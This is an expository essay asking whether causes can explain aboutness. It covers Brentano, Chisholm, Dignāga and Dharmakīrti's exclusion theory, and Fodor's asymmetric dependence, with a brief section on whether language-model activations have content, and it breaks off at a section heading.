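# Whether intentionality can be explained causally, and whether the internal states of language models are about anything

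## What aboutness is and what a causal account of it must explain

Intentionality, or aboutness, is the property by which a thought, a sentence or a picture is about something. When a person sees smoke above a ridge and judges that there is fire on the hill, her thought is about a hill and a fire, both outside her head, and she is right or wrong depending on whether the hill is burning. Philosophers disagree over whether causes alone can explain how a state comes to be about something. Buddhist logicians in India were arguing over a version of this question in the sixth century, and it became a central problem of the philosophy of mind in the twentieth. Large language models are a new kind of case, since they produce fluent sentences about hills and fires after learning from text.

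According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, the word "intentionality" goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the idea behind it is that a mind points at its object roughly as an archer aims at a target. The word has little to do with intending to do something, which is only one of many states with this property, along with believing, fearing and hoping.

The content of the person's thought is what it represents: that there is fire on the hill. Its vehicle is the physical state that carries this content, presumably a pattern of neural activity in her brain. The distinction matters because the neural activity has a location and lasts a fraction of a second, whereas the content is true or false. The same content can also have very different vehicles, such as the brain states of two people who both judge that the hill is on fire, or the ink in a logbook where a ranger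 has written "fire on the hill."

Smoke is related to fire too, but a thought about fire differs from smoke in that it can be mistaken. The British philosopher Paul Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished two senses of "mean" that bring out this difference. Spots on a patient's skin mean measles in what Grice called the natural sense, so nobody can say that the spots meant measles but the patient didn't have it. Three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full in the non-natural sense, and one can add that it isn't full and the conductor made a mistake. Smoke means fire naturally, so if there is no fire, the smoke did not mean fire. A person's judgement that there is fire is like the bell. If she sees something grey on a ridge and judges that there is fire, but it turns out to be mist, she still judged that there was fire, and she was wrong.

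Philosophers who try to explain thought in simpler terms often start from natural information, the reliable correlation by which one thing indicates another. According to the American philosopher Fred Dretske, a device's state carries information about a property when a law connects the two. The height of a thermometer's mercury column carries information about the temperature in this way, even if nobody reads it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation". It points out that on the most permissive usage, a person's heart rate represents her excitement and green leaves represent past sunlight. Information of this kind is everywhere, so a causal account must explain what more a thought needs to be about something.

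### Brentano's thesis and Chisholm's version of it

Franz Brentano brought the topic into modern philosophy in 1874, in his *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*. He claimed that every mental phenomenon contains an object within itself (in love something is loved, in judgement something is affirmed or denied) and that no physical phenomenon does. He called this the "intentional inexistence" of the object, and many later readers thought he was worrying about things that do not exist, such as unicorns. Tim Crane, in *Brentano’s concept of intentional inexistence*, argues that they misread him and that the phrase meant existence *in* the mental act. In 1874 Brentano thought that all objects of thought exist there, because he thought that science studies only appearances. The worry about nonexistent things came later. In 1911 he wrote that a person who thinks must exist but that what she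 thinks of need not, and he wondered whether thinking of something is a relation at all or only "quasi-relational".

In 1957 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, restated the thesis as a claim about sentences. He gave three marks by which a sentence counts as intentional:

- Neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the thing it mentions exists, or that it doesn't. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" has this mark. "Diogenes sits in his tub" lacks it, since there has to be a tub.
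- Neither the sentence nor its denial settles whether the clause inside it is true, as with "James believes there are tigers in India".
- Swapping one description of a thing for another can turn a truth into a falsehood. Most people knew in 1944 that Eisenhower was in command, but they did not know that the man who would succeed Truman was in command.

Chisholm held that people can describe everything merely physical without intentional sentences, but that to describe believing, wanting or perceiving they need either such sentences or special psychological terms coined to replace them.

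The logical behaviour of a report is an unreliable test for intentionality. Anyone who saw the writer Romain Gary also saw Émile Ajar, since they were the same man, so some reports of seeing allow one name to replace the other, even though seeing is presumably *of* something. Statements of natural law can resist this kind of substitution, yet laws are not about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that a report's logical behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for the intentionality of what it reports.

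The more durable part of Chisholm's chapter is its challenge to define "believes" or "refers to" without using another word of the same family. He considered several attempts, including one by the logician Rudolf Carnap. Carnap proposed, roughly, that for a speaker called Karl, the German word *Hund* (dog) applies to whatever meets the condition an object must meet for Karl to be willing to call it *Hund*. But if Karl mistakes a fox for a dog, the fox meets that condition, so the definition wrongly counts it as a *Hund*. One could count only what Karl calls things more often than not, but if he has met just one fox and misidentified it, his word *Fuchs* (fox) would no longer apply to foxes. The definition does work if it refers to the condition Karl *believes* the object meets, but then it uses one of the words it was supposed to avoid.

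### Four things to explain

Karl's fox is one of several difficulties that any account of content has to deal with, whether it is causal or not.

A causal account must explain which of a state's many causes the state is about. Suppose a person sees smoke and judges that there is a fire. Burning brush releases particles that scatter light, the light reaches her retinas, and signals pass through her visual cortex before she makes the judgement. Her judgement may correlate with every link in this chain, yet she is thinking about the fire and not her retinas. Neuroscientists face the same problem with single neurons. Some neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one, but Baker and colleagues note that correlation alone doesn't determine whether such a neuron represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a bit of texture.

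A causal account of aboutness must also allow for misrepresentation. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. She reaches left for a cup that is on her right, and it is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where the cup is. But her visual states depend on the scene just as tightly as anyone else's, so measuring the information they carry does not reveal the error. Likewise, if the judgement "fire" meant whatever reliably causes it, a person who regularly mistakes mist for fire would be judging, correctly, that there is fire-or-mist. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Crane (1998), in *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, reports that causal theories have had great difficulty with misrepresentation and that discussion has concentrated on it. The difficulty is that a mistake need not be unusual, since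 people can make the same one most of the time.

A causal account must also explain thoughts about what is absent or does not exist. Cleopatra can kiss Caesar only if he exists, but a reader can love Anna Karenina, who does not. Some absent things are easier for a causal account than others. Dinosaurs left bones, and a chain of causes runs from the animals through the bones to a person's thought about them. A fire that will break out next summer has not caused anything yet, and dragons never will, because they do not exist. One could try to explain the thought of a dragon as a combination of thoughts that real things have caused, such as thoughts of lizards, wings and flames, but that requires some account of how these combine into a thought of one animal. Numbers look harder still, because they are not in space or time.

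Finally, a thought presents its object under one description and not another. The German logician Gottlob Frege raised this puzzle in 1892, and the usual example is the planet Venus, which people once named twice, as the evening star (Hesperus) and the morning star (Phosphorus). Someone can see Hesperus and believe that it is shining without believing that Phosphorus is shining, because she thinks they are different planets. The light comes from the same planet under either name, so the identity of the cause does not distinguish the two beliefs. Natural information is slightly selective too, but less so than belief. A compass carries information about the North Pole but not about where polar bears live, because no law keeps the bears there. But if a law connects electric current with voltage, a needle that indicates one also indicates the other, whereas a person can believe that a current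 is flowing without believing anything about voltage.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

A causal account of aboutness claims that causes explain the content of thoughts. This is different from claiming that thoughts have causes, which few people dispute. The smoke, together with the person's eyes and what she had learned about fires, caused her judgement. It is also different from the stronger claim that thoughts are physical, so that her judgement is a state of her brain and nothing more. To show that causes explain content, someone has to complete the statement "state R represents X if and only if ..." using only causes, laws, correlations and histories, without appealing to what anyone means, believes or has reason to think.

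Someone can accept the first two claims and deny this one. She may agree that the judgement is an event in the brain, and that physiology will one day trace every step from the hillside to that event, but still hold that no such history makes the judgement *mistaken* when the grey stuff is mist. A mistake falls short of a standard, she may argue, and a list of causes contains no standards. Followers of Kant and Wilfrid Sellars add that judging places a thinker in a "space of reasons", where others can ask her to justify herself. Donald Davidson held that every mental event is a physical event, but he was among the philosophers who doubted that anyone could explain content causally.

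W. V. Quine agreed with Chisholm that nobody can define intentional words in other terms. He thought we must therefore either give the intentional vocabulary a science of its own and abandon physicalism, the view that everything is physical, or keep physicalism and treat the vocabulary as baseless. This choice looks less forced once we separate the claim that thoughts are physical from the claim that their contents are definable in physical terms. Quine's dilemma assumes that the first claim implies the second, and a Davidsonian rejects that assumption.

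The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. If a stroke destroys someone's ability to recognise faces, that is good evidence that recognising faces depends on the brain, and some evidence that thoughts are physical. But it does not show what made the lost states *about* faces.

### Original and derived intentionality

A blue line on a walker's map is about a stream only because cartographers drew it for that purpose and walkers read it that way. If they had settled on blue for footpaths, the same line would have been about a path. Aboutness that depends on use or interpretation in this way is called derived intentionality. A state has original intentionality if it is about something without anyone using or interpreting it, and many philosophers think that human thoughts are like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example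 of the percent sign, which owes its meaning to a social arrangement, whereas people could think about percentages before there was any sign for them. Chisholm, in a footnote, quotes a comparison of a sentence's meaning to moonlight, which can be understood only by going to its source, the sun.

According to Grice's theory of non-natural meaning, a speaker means something by an utterance when she intends it to produce an effect in an audience, such as a belief, by getting them to recognise that intention. This may well explain how the bus bell has its meaning, but the explanation relies on the conductor's intentions, which are already about something. A causal account of content therefore aims to explain how the thoughts behind signs come to be about anything.

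On the usual view, thoughts can be wrong even though nobody gave them their meaning, and a causal account of aboutness must explain how. Smoke indicates fire without anyone assigning it a meaning, but smoke is never mistaken. A bell can give a false signal, but only because people gave its ring a meaning. Daniel Dennett rejects a sharp line between the original intentionality usually attributed to thoughts and the derived intentionality of signals like the bell, arguing that natural selection produced the original kind.

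### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple computing units arranged in layers and joined by connections with adjustable numerical weights. It operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each input, the network computes lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer and uses them to assign a probability to every possible next token. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages of training. First, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting each next token in a body of text that often runs to trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, so that it favours helpful and honest answers.

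If a language model has contents of its own, its activations probably carry them. Researchers study activations mainly with probes and interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some feature off the activations. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a probe might recover that the subject is plural, which shows only that the information is present. In an intervention, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. If erasing the information about number makes the model write "is" where it had written "are", the model was using that information.

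Millière and Buckner argue that even both results together do not establish that the activation can be correct or incorrect about anything, since a mere link in a causal chain would pass the same tests. They think establishing this requires a theory of what the activation is supposed to be about.

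## Dignāga and Dharmakīrti on causes as the objects of thought

Buddhist philosophers in India began with a causal account of perception. According to their older scholastic literature, the Abhidharma, a moment of seeing depends on an eye and a visible form to arise, and a moment of hearing depends on an ear and a sound. In the fifth century, Vasubandhu distinguished two ways something can be an object. The field of a sense is whatever that sense acts on, and the object of cognition (*ālambana*) is what the mind grasps when a cognition arises.

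Two Buddhist schools disagreed about whether the mind knows the same thing that the sense meets, as Chen-Kuo Lin (2009) explains in *Object of cognition in Dignāga's Ālambanaparīkṣāvṛtti*. The Sarvāstivādins thought that it does, and that the sense organ, the thing and the awareness exist at the same moment. They also held that nobody can be aware of what doesn't exist, so past and future things must be real, since people think about them. The Sautrāntikas replied that a cause comes before its effect. By the time someone is aware of a flash of lightning, the flash is over, and she knows a representation of it. They also allowed that a cognition can have something nonexistent as its object.

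### Dignāga's two conditions

Dignāga (c. 480–540) accepted that a cognition needs a cause and asked what could qualify as its object. His *Investigation of the Object* (*Ālambanaparīkṣā*) consists of eight verses with his own short commentary. The Sanskrit original is lost, but N. Aiyaswami Sastri reconstructed the work and translated it into English in Dinnāga and Dharmapāla's *Ālambanaparīkṣā and Vṛtti* (1942), which also contains extracts from a later commentator, Vinītadeva.

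Dignāga sets two conditions. Something is the object of a cognition only if:

- it causes the cognition, and
- the cognition has its form, so that it appears in the cognition.

Dignāga needs the second condition to rule out the sense organs as objects of perception. An eye is one of the causes of seeing, but a person who sees a pot doesn't see her own eye. This is the earlier difficulty about the fire and the retinas. Dignāga answers that the object is the cause whose form appears in the cognition.

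Translators disagree about what this "turning up" means. In *Dignāga's Investigation of the Percept* (2017), Douglas Duckworth and his co-translators have Dignāga reject one candidate, atoms, because "they do not appear to cognition". Klaus-Dieter Mathes, reviewing the book for Reading Religion, argues that the Tibetan means that the cognition does not possess the atoms' image. Mathes's reading suits a causal account better, since it requires only that the cognition take on a certain form, not that anything appear to anyone.

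Dignāga then considers the candidates that realists had proposed. His Buddhist opponents believed that material things consist of indivisible atoms and that, strictly speaking, only atoms are real. Atoms meet the first condition, because they have effects and might well cause a cognition, but they fail the second, because nobody's experience of a pot has the form of an atom. Mathes adds that if atoms did pass on their form, everything would look round, since all atoms are round.

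A composite such as a pot has the opposite problem. It appears in perception, but if only atoms are real, the pot is not an additional thing that could cause the perception. Dignāga compares it to a double moon. A person with an eye defect may see two moons, but the second cannot cause her experience because it does not exist.

Some realists tried to combine the two proposals. They pointed out that a single thing has many properties and that each sense detects only some of them, so perhaps atoms also have a "combined form" that people perceive. Dignāga replies that a pot and a cup would then look the same, since their atoms do not differ. Vinītadeva adds that the pot's greater number of atoms might explain why someone sees a larger vessel, but not why she sees a pot rather than a cup. The realist can say that the pot has a neck and the cup doesn't, but Dignāga answers that this difference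 of shape exists only in the composites, which are not real.

This leaves an object inside the cognition. Dignāga concludes that a person is aware of an aspect of her own consciousness, which looks to her as if it were outside. The aspect appears in the cognition, so it meets the second condition. It is harder to see how it could meet the first, since part of a cognition would have to cause the cognition it belongs to. Vinītadeva has an opponent object that one might as well say an ox's two horns produce each other.

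Dignāga gives two answers. The first is that the aspect is present whenever the cognition is and absent whenever it isn't, which logicians accept as the mark of cause and effect. This seems too weak, since the same is true of the horns. The second is that the appearance of an object leaves a force (*śakti*) in consciousness, which later produces a cognition of the same kind. He treats the sense organs in the same way. People infer from seeing that they have a power of sight, but according to Vinītadeva they can't infer from this that the organ is material, just as they can't infer from smoke whether leaves or grass are burning. The second answer is better because it puts the cause before the effect, but it invites the objection that the force should then count as the object. Kumārila, a philosopher of the Brahmanical Mīmāṃsā school, rejected both answers.

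Even if one of these answers works, idealism does not obviously follow. Lin observes that the immediate object could be internal while external things also exist, and he thinks this is why some scholars read Dignāga as an idealist and others as a Sautrāntika. The argument also depends on the premise that composites have no effects. Someone who thinks that a pot can hold water will say that the pot both causes her perception and appears in it, and she can accept Dignāga's two conditions without concluding that the object is internal. Dignāga may not have kept to the premise either. Junjie Chu notes that in the *Compendium of Epistemology* he lets perception take many atoms together as its object, and that an opponent accused him of contradicting his earlier refutation.

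The internal object also makes error hard to explain. A person who sees two moons has an inner appearance of two moons, and this appearance seems to meet both conditions as well as any other does. Dignāga can say that she wrongly takes it for something external, but everyone who sees one moon makes the same mistake, so this doesn't explain why seeing two is an error and seeing one is not.

### Only what has effects is real

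Dharmakīrti, who lived in the sixth or seventh century, wrote his longest work, the *Commentary on Epistemology* (*Pramāṇavārttika*), as a commentary on Dignāga's *Compendium*. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dharmakīrti* (2011), Tom Tillemans suggests that the causal theories it relies on so heavily are largely Dharmakīrti's own. Dharmakīrti eventually became an idealist, but he wrote most of the *Commentary* as if external objects exist. John Dunne, in *Foundations of Dharmakīrti's Philosophy*, accordingly treats external realism as one level of Dharmakīrti's analysis. Tillemans finds it striking how little the move to idealism changes the rest of the system, so we can explain the theory using ordinary objects such as fires and cows.

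Dharmakīrti starts from the principle that only what has effects is real. A particular fire burns fuel and warms hands, but the universal *fire*, the single nature that all fires supposedly share, does neither. He therefore counts the universal as a fiction, though one that is useful in thought and speech. One of his followers jokingly compared a man who looks at his five fingers and believes in a sixth thing, fingerhood, to a man who believes he has horns on his head.

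Dharmakīrti holds that anything real is always having some effect, and argues that nothing can produce new effects while staying the same. He infers that nothing real lasts longer than a moment. A seed that sits unchanged in a jar for months and then sprouts when it meets soil and water might seem to be a counterexample. Dharmakīrti and his commentators reply that if the seed hasn't changed, the soil and water caused the sprout and the seed didn't, because the seed was there all along without sprouting. Tillemans thinks this is reasonable, and compares it to the way an epidemiologist discounts whatever stayed constant before and during an outbreak. The analogy seems weaker for oxygen, which is in the air long before a match is struck and still helps to cause the flame. But Dharmakīrti needs the principle that unchanging things can't produce new effects, since it leaves a world of momentary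 particulars that each have their own powers and share no common nature.

Perception is in direct causal contact with this world. A particular fire causes a corresponding image in the mind, and the image doesn't classify it as a fire or as anything else. But when someone sees smoke and judges that there is fire on the hill, she is classifying, and her thought has a generality that the particulars lack. Dharmakīrti therefore holds that all conceptual thought is in a sense mistaken, because it adds universals that aren't there.

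Dharmakīrti nevertheless counts inference as a source of knowledge, provided it rests on the right connection. Brendan Gillon and Richard Hayes (2008), who translated part of the *Commentary*, explain that for him repeated observation is never enough. Someone who has always seen smoke with fire can't rule out an exception tomorrow unless she knows that fire causes smoke. Dharmakīrti even says that if something smoky didn't come from a fire then it wasn't smoke, and that if a termite mound could produce real smoke then it would be on fire. So smoke means fire in Grice's natural sense, and there is never smoke without fire. Dharmakīrti's theory of concepts is supposed to explain how the person's thought can be about fires, and can be wrong, although nothing general exists for it to name.

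### Fires, fever herbs and "not non-cow"

Dignāga had already proposed that a general term picks things out by exclusion, or *apoha*. "Cow" applies to an animal because the animal is not a non-cow. The double negative let him use the word "cow" without believing in a universal. If Daisy and Bess are both cows, a realist will say that they share something, whereas Dignāga can say that they share only the absence of something. Buddhists of his school thought absences less real than presences.

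Kumārila objected that this is circular. To understand "cow" as "not non-cow", a person has to know what a non-cow is, and she can't know that unless she already knows what a cow is.

Some modern philosophers have tried to save the exclusion theory by looking more closely at the negations. Mark Siderits argues that the two "nots" are of different kinds, so they don't cancel out. For example, a stone is not impolite, but it isn't polite either. This explains how a double negation might express something new. Tillemans doubts that such readings achieve what the nominalist wants, and asks why anyone would understand words through what they exclude.

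Dharmakīrti's own version relies on causes. Suppose a person has seen several fires. Each was a different particular and caused a different image in her mind, but each image, together with her habits and the memory traces (*vāsanā*) of past experience, led her to the same judgement, "this is fire", while images of rivers and trees did not. The fires form a group because they have this effect on her, and she thinks of them through a generic image that excludes everything that lacks it. Her thought is about fires because fires caused the images that led to it.

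Words enter the causal chain later, when someone decides to call a sample "fire". Other speakers adopt the convention, which links their use of the word to that original sample. Tillemans compares this to modern causal theories of reference, such as Saul Kripke's. In these theories, a proper name refers to a person through a chain of speakers that goes back to a first naming, whether or not the speakers can describe her correctly.

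A realist will ask why all these fires lead to the same judgement if they have nothing in common. Dharmakīrti replies with an example from medicine. Several different plants reduce fever, but nobody can point to a shared ingredient or property that explains this. People group them as fever remedies because they all reduce fever. The realist can still insist that the plants share the power to reduce fever, but Dharmakīrti answers that each plant has its own power and works in its own way. Likewise, each fire leads to the judgement "this is fire" in its own way.

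The example shows that a common effect need not come from a common cause, but it doesn't explain what makes two judgements the same. Judgements are momentary particulars too, so if two fires belong together because they cause the same judgement, something has to make those judgements the same. Charles Goodman, in a review of Dan Arnold's *Brains, Buddhas, and Believing*, argues that this is no difficulty, because if one mental particular can represent something past, another can represent that two past experiences felt alike. He may be right, but his argument assumes that mental particulars can have contents, which is what a causal account of aboutness has to explain.

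Catherine Prueitt (2023), in *Apoha*, emphasises the role of goals. Any real thing differs from everything else in infinitely many respects, so a creature has to ignore most of the differences to act. Someone who wants to get warm can ignore whether the fire is burning pine or dung, because either will do. Grouping things by goals makes it more plausible that fires form a group without sharing a nature, and it lets different creatures group things differently. But wanting to get warm is also about something, so the goal needs a causal explanation too.

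Dharmakīrti gives two replies to Kumārila's charge of circularity. The first is that a realist who teaches the word "cow" by pointing at a cow must also convey which things the word excludes, so he has to appeal to non-cows as much as the Buddhist does. At best this shows that both accounts face the problem. The second reply, which is causal, is stronger. Before a child learns the word "cow", some animals already lead her to a common judgement and other things don't. She therefore sorts cows from non-cows without having either concept, and the word attaches to this existing division. Tillemans agrees that the charge has less force against the causal version, because the exclusion no longer has to pick out the cows.

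Exclusions still help with a different problem, raised by Hesperus and Phosphorus. According to Dharmakīrti, everything produced is impermanent and everything impermanent is produced, so the two terms apply to the same things. But "sound is impermanent because it is produced" gives a reason, while "sound is impermanent because it is impermanent" doesn't. He says the terms express different exclusions. This distinguishes the two thoughts, but it is less clear how causes explain the difference, since the same particulars cause both.

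### The gleam and the gem

If all conceptual thought is mistaken, Dharmakīrti has to explain why some of it is so useful. In the *Commentary* he imagines two people who each see a gleam, take it for a gem and run towards it. One gleam comes from a gem and the other from a lamp. Both people are wrong, because a gleam is not a gem, but the one who saw the gem's gleam still finds a gem.

An inference is like the first person's mistake. Someone who infers a fire from smoke has a generic image in mind, and the image is not a fire. But a real fire produced the smoke that led to her thought, so she can walk up the hill and find it. If she had mistaken mist for smoke, she might find no fire there. Dharmakīrti can therefore distinguish two senses of "error". All conceptual thoughts misdescribe the world by presenting particular things as general, but only some cause the people who act on them to fail.

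The disjunction problem arises here because lamps sometimes cause the judgement "gem", so a crude causal theory would conclude that the judgement means *gem-or-lamp*. Dharmakīrti can reply that acting on the judgement succeeds only when a gem caused it. But success depends on what the person wanted. Finding a lamp disappoints her only if she expected a gem, and that expectation is already about gems. He could explain the expectation by earlier encounters with gems, which left traces in her mind, but any lamps that fooled her before would have left traces too.

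Dharmakīrti similarly holds that a cognition is reliable if it is a sound basis for action. A person can confirm that she saw a vase by finding that it holds water, as she expected and wished. Some scholars have called him a pragmatist because of such passages, but Tillemans thinks he was a pragmatist only about justification. On this reading, she can tell that her cognition was right because the vase holds water, but it was right because it corresponded, in a weak sense, to the thing. Something other than success must therefore give the thought its content.

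### How causal the theory is

Specialists disagree about whether causation alone determines what a word or thought refers to. Readers such as Bimal Matilal take exclusion to be descriptive, so that the word "cow" applies to whatever fits the description "not non-cow". They are mostly explaining Dignāga, for whom this is plausible. On Tillemans's reading, Dharmakīrti instead explained reference by the causal chain and kept the exclusions for a metaphysical purpose. People think of a generic image as if it belonged to many things at once. Dharmakīrti treats this apparent sharing as a mere negation, so he doesn't have to admit that many things share anything real. Tillemans takes this last point from Dunne. He also considers whether Dharmakīrti had a hybrid theory, partly causal and partly descriptive, but finds it unclear how the two parts would combine.

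Alexander Yiannopoulos, in *The Structure of Dharmakīrti's Philosophy* (2020), is more cautious about perception as well, and devotes a chapter to the "(non-)causal structure of cognition". Dignāga's two conditions, which Dharmakīrti inherits, give a reason for caution. A fire causes the perceptual image, but the image must also correspond to the fire, and correspondence is a different relation from causation.

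The causal theory of words also has trouble with a word's first use. Tillemans describes the original naming as purely causal, because it does not rely on a description. But he also describes it as a choice, in which the speaker intends to call one sample "blue" rather than another. That intention is about the sample, so the theory depends on a state that already has content, much as Grice's theory did. (Arnold presses a related objection, drawing on the Mīmāṃsā and Madhyamaka schools.) Dharmakīrti could answer that perceptions and memory traces cause the intention too. He would still have to extend his causal account to intentions, and whether that would help depends on whether the account works for judgements.

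### A causal theory that isn't physicalist

Many of the causes by which Dharmakīrti explains thoughts are mental, so his account is not an early form of physicalism, even though these causes are impersonal and he leaves no room for a lasting self. Both he and Dignāga held that every conscious state is aware of itself, a doctrine known as reflexive awareness (*svasaṃvitti*). When someone sees blue, she is aware of the blue and, without any further act of thought, of seeing it. Tillemans describes this self-awareness as a condition of sentience: digestion lacks it, whereas an experience has it and so can later be remembered. Through reflexive awareness, a person knows only that a thought is occurring, not whether it is justified or even whether it is a delusion.

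Dharmakīrti also uses the doctrine to argue for idealism. Nobody apprehends blue without the awareness of blue, and he infers that blue and the awareness of it are not distinct. Jan Westerhoff (2013), in another review of Arnold's book, explains why an idealist of this school needs reflexive awareness. If there are no external objects, a mind that seems to perceive one must really be perceiving itself.

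Dharmakīrti's argument for rebirth shows most clearly that he was not a physicalist. He was defending the claim that the Buddha perfected his compassion over many lives, and his opponents objected that minds depend on bodies and end with them. Dharmakīrti replied that a moment of consciousness can only come from an earlier moment of consciousness. Today's awareness came from yesterday's, and so on back to birth. The first moment of awareness in this life also needs a cause of the same kind, so it must have come from a conscious moment in a previous life. That moment needs a cause of the same kind too, so the series has no beginning.

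A physicalist will reject the premise that only consciousness can produce consciousness, and Dharmakīrti's general view of causes offers some support. If different plants can reduce fever without having anything in common, it isn't obvious why a brain couldn't produce awareness without resembling it.

The argument also changes what Dharmakīrti's causal account explains. Modern causal theorists usually want to know how a world without thoughts came to contain states that are about things. Dharmakīrti holds that there was never such a world, because every mind's past has no beginning. He can therefore explain any thought by the perceptions and traces that came before it, without having to describe a first thought that was about something.

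## Fodor on meaning as lawful dependence on a cause

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) also wanted to explain aboutness by causes, but as a physicalist he could not appeal to a beginningless series of minds. Dan Arnold, who compares him with Dharmakīrti, thinks both accounts fail for a similar reason. In Fodor's account, symbols inside the head cause one another because of their form, and they get their content from a separate causal relation to the world.

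### Symbols that work by their form

According to Fodor's representational theory of mind, a person who believes there is a horse in the field stands in a certain relation to an inner sentence that means there is a horse in the field. If she hopes there is one, she stands in a different relation to the same sentence. Fodor thought these sentences belong to an inner language with its own grammar, sometimes called Mentalese. This would explain why anyone who can think the book is to the left of the cup can also think the cup is to the left of the book, since the two thoughts have the same parts in a different order.

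The theory relies on the mathematician Alan Turing's work on computation, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* explains. Suppose someone has the inner sentence "if John ran, then Mary swam" and then acquires the sentence "John ran". A mechanism that detects only the shapes of symbols can match "John ran" to the first half of the longer sentence and produce "Mary swam", without detecting who John is. The third sentence is true if the first two are, so a process that works by form alone can still lead from truths to truths. Fodor thought this was the first plausible account of how something mechanical could be rational.

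In 1980 he drew a consequence from it in "Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology", which John Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*. If mental processes respond only to the form of symbols, a symbol's truth or reference does not affect them. Psychologists can therefore describe these processes without mentioning anything outside the thinker. Fodor called this policy "methodological solipsism", a phrase he borrowed from Hilary Putnam, though he did not doubt that the outside world exists.

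One of Fodor's examples was a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, which discussed and rearranged a set of simulated blocks. Winograd had arranged the machine's memory as it would have been if the blocks were real, and the program ran just as well. Fodor called it "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". He made the same point about a machine that answers baseball questions by typing "Robin Roberts won 28". The programmer may take this to be about the pitcher Robin Roberts, but his interpretation has no effect on the computation.

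Fodor's main reason for the policy was that people act on the way they represent things. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, and Jocasta was his mother, but nobody could predict what he did from "he wanted to marry his mother". His inner symbol for her was equivalent to "Jocasta", and a symbol with a different form could have had different effects even though it referred to the same woman. Fodor later applied this to thoughts about Hesperus and Phosphorus, which on his view have the same content and differ only in the symbols that carry it, so he can't use content to explain why someone who wants to see Hesperus doesn't look for Phosphorus.

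None of this explains why Fodor's own thoughts about Roberts were about Roberts. In 1980 he assumed that some causal relation made them so, but doubted that any science would find it. A science of how thoughts relate to salt would need laws about salt, and laws apply to salt as sodium chloride, not as "what Granny likes with her herring". Psychologists would therefore have to wait for chemists and scientists in every other field to finish their work.

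By 1987 Fodor was trying to describe the relation between a symbol and what it means after all. This was a less ambitious task, because he could say in general what would make a symbol mean salt without knowing any chemistry. He had also rejected the main alternative, on which a symbol gets its content from the inferences a person draws with it. Nearly everyone has some odd belief about dogs, so if all their inferences counted, no two people would share the concept of a dog. Fodor thought nobody could say which inferences to leave out. The philosopher George Berkeley, for example, believed chairs are mental but still seems to have had the concept of a chair.

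### The cow at dusk

The simplest causal theory is that a symbol means whatever reliably causes it. On this theory, a person's inner symbol HORSE means *horse* because horses reliably cause it.

Suppose she sees a cow across a field at dusk and takes it for a horse. Her thought should be false. But if she often makes this mistake, cows at dusk reliably cause HORSE too, so on the simple theory HORSE means *horse or cow at dusk* and her thought is true. This is the disjunction problem, which Fodor made famous. The example of the mist and the fire raised the same problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise it against researchers who infer what a machine-learning model represents from correlations alone.

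Some causes of HORSE are neither horses nor things mistaken for horses. A saddle may make someone think of horses, and so may the question "What animal pulls a cart?" HORSE keeps its meaning even though many different things cause it, a feature of meaning that Fodor called "robustness".

Dennis Stampe had suggested in 1977 that only the causes that operate in normal conditions matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this doesn't obviously exclude the question about the cart, because hearing a question is normal. Fodor also objected that if only horses cause HORSE in good light, it might mean *horse in good light*. And even if HORSE means *horse* when the light is good, something still has to explain why it doesn't mean *horse or cow* at dusk. Other philosophers appealed to the symbol's function, but Fodor thought that functions also leave open which of these meanings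 the symbol has.

### The conditions

Fodor starts his own solution by observing that the cow causes HORSE only because horses do. Lancaster University's course notes on *A Theory of Content* illustrate this kind of dependence with naming and paging. People can name someone without ever paging her, but they can't page her by name unless she already has one.

In *A Theory of Content and Other Essays* (1990), Fodor turned this into a set of conditions. As Aydede (1997), in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, states them, a symbol in Mentalese means *X* if:

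1. It is a law that Xs cause the symbol.
2. If it is also a law that some other kind of thing, Y, causes the symbol, the second law depends on the first and the first does not depend on the second. This dependence is synchronic, which means that if the first law failed, the second would fail at the same moment.
3. Some things that are not Xs actually cause the symbol.

Horses cause HORSE, so the first condition holds, and the cow at dusk meets the third. The second holds because the cow connection depends on the horse connection and not the other way round. If horses did not cause HORSE in this person, a cow that looked like a horse would not cause it either. But if she learned to recognise cows at dusk, they would stop causing HORSE and horses would still cause it. So HORSE means *horse*, and she was wrong about the cow.

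The same test excludes *horse or cow* as the meaning of HORSE. Any law that horses or cows cause HORSE holds only because horses cause it, and horses could cause HORSE even if cows did not. If a symbol meant livestock, horses and cows would both cause it, and neither connection would depend on the other.

Fodor's account improves on Dharmakīrti's treatment of the gleam and the gem. Fodor can say that lamps cause the thought "gem" only because gems do, without mentioning what the person running towards the lamp wanted or expected.

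Fodor requires the dependence to be synchronic because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. Food made the dogs salivate, and later a bell did too, but only because Pavlov had paired it with food. The bell's effect therefore depended on the food's effect, yet salivation doesn't mean *food*. Fodor answers that this dependence is historical. Once a dog has learned the association, the bell could still make it salivate for a while even if food no longer did.

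Fodor's conditions concern what would cause a symbol, so a thinker's past doesn't matter. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact copy of him. Fodor thought this "Swampman" would immediately have thoughts about water and about what day it was, because it would have all of Davidson's dispositions.

### The look of a horse

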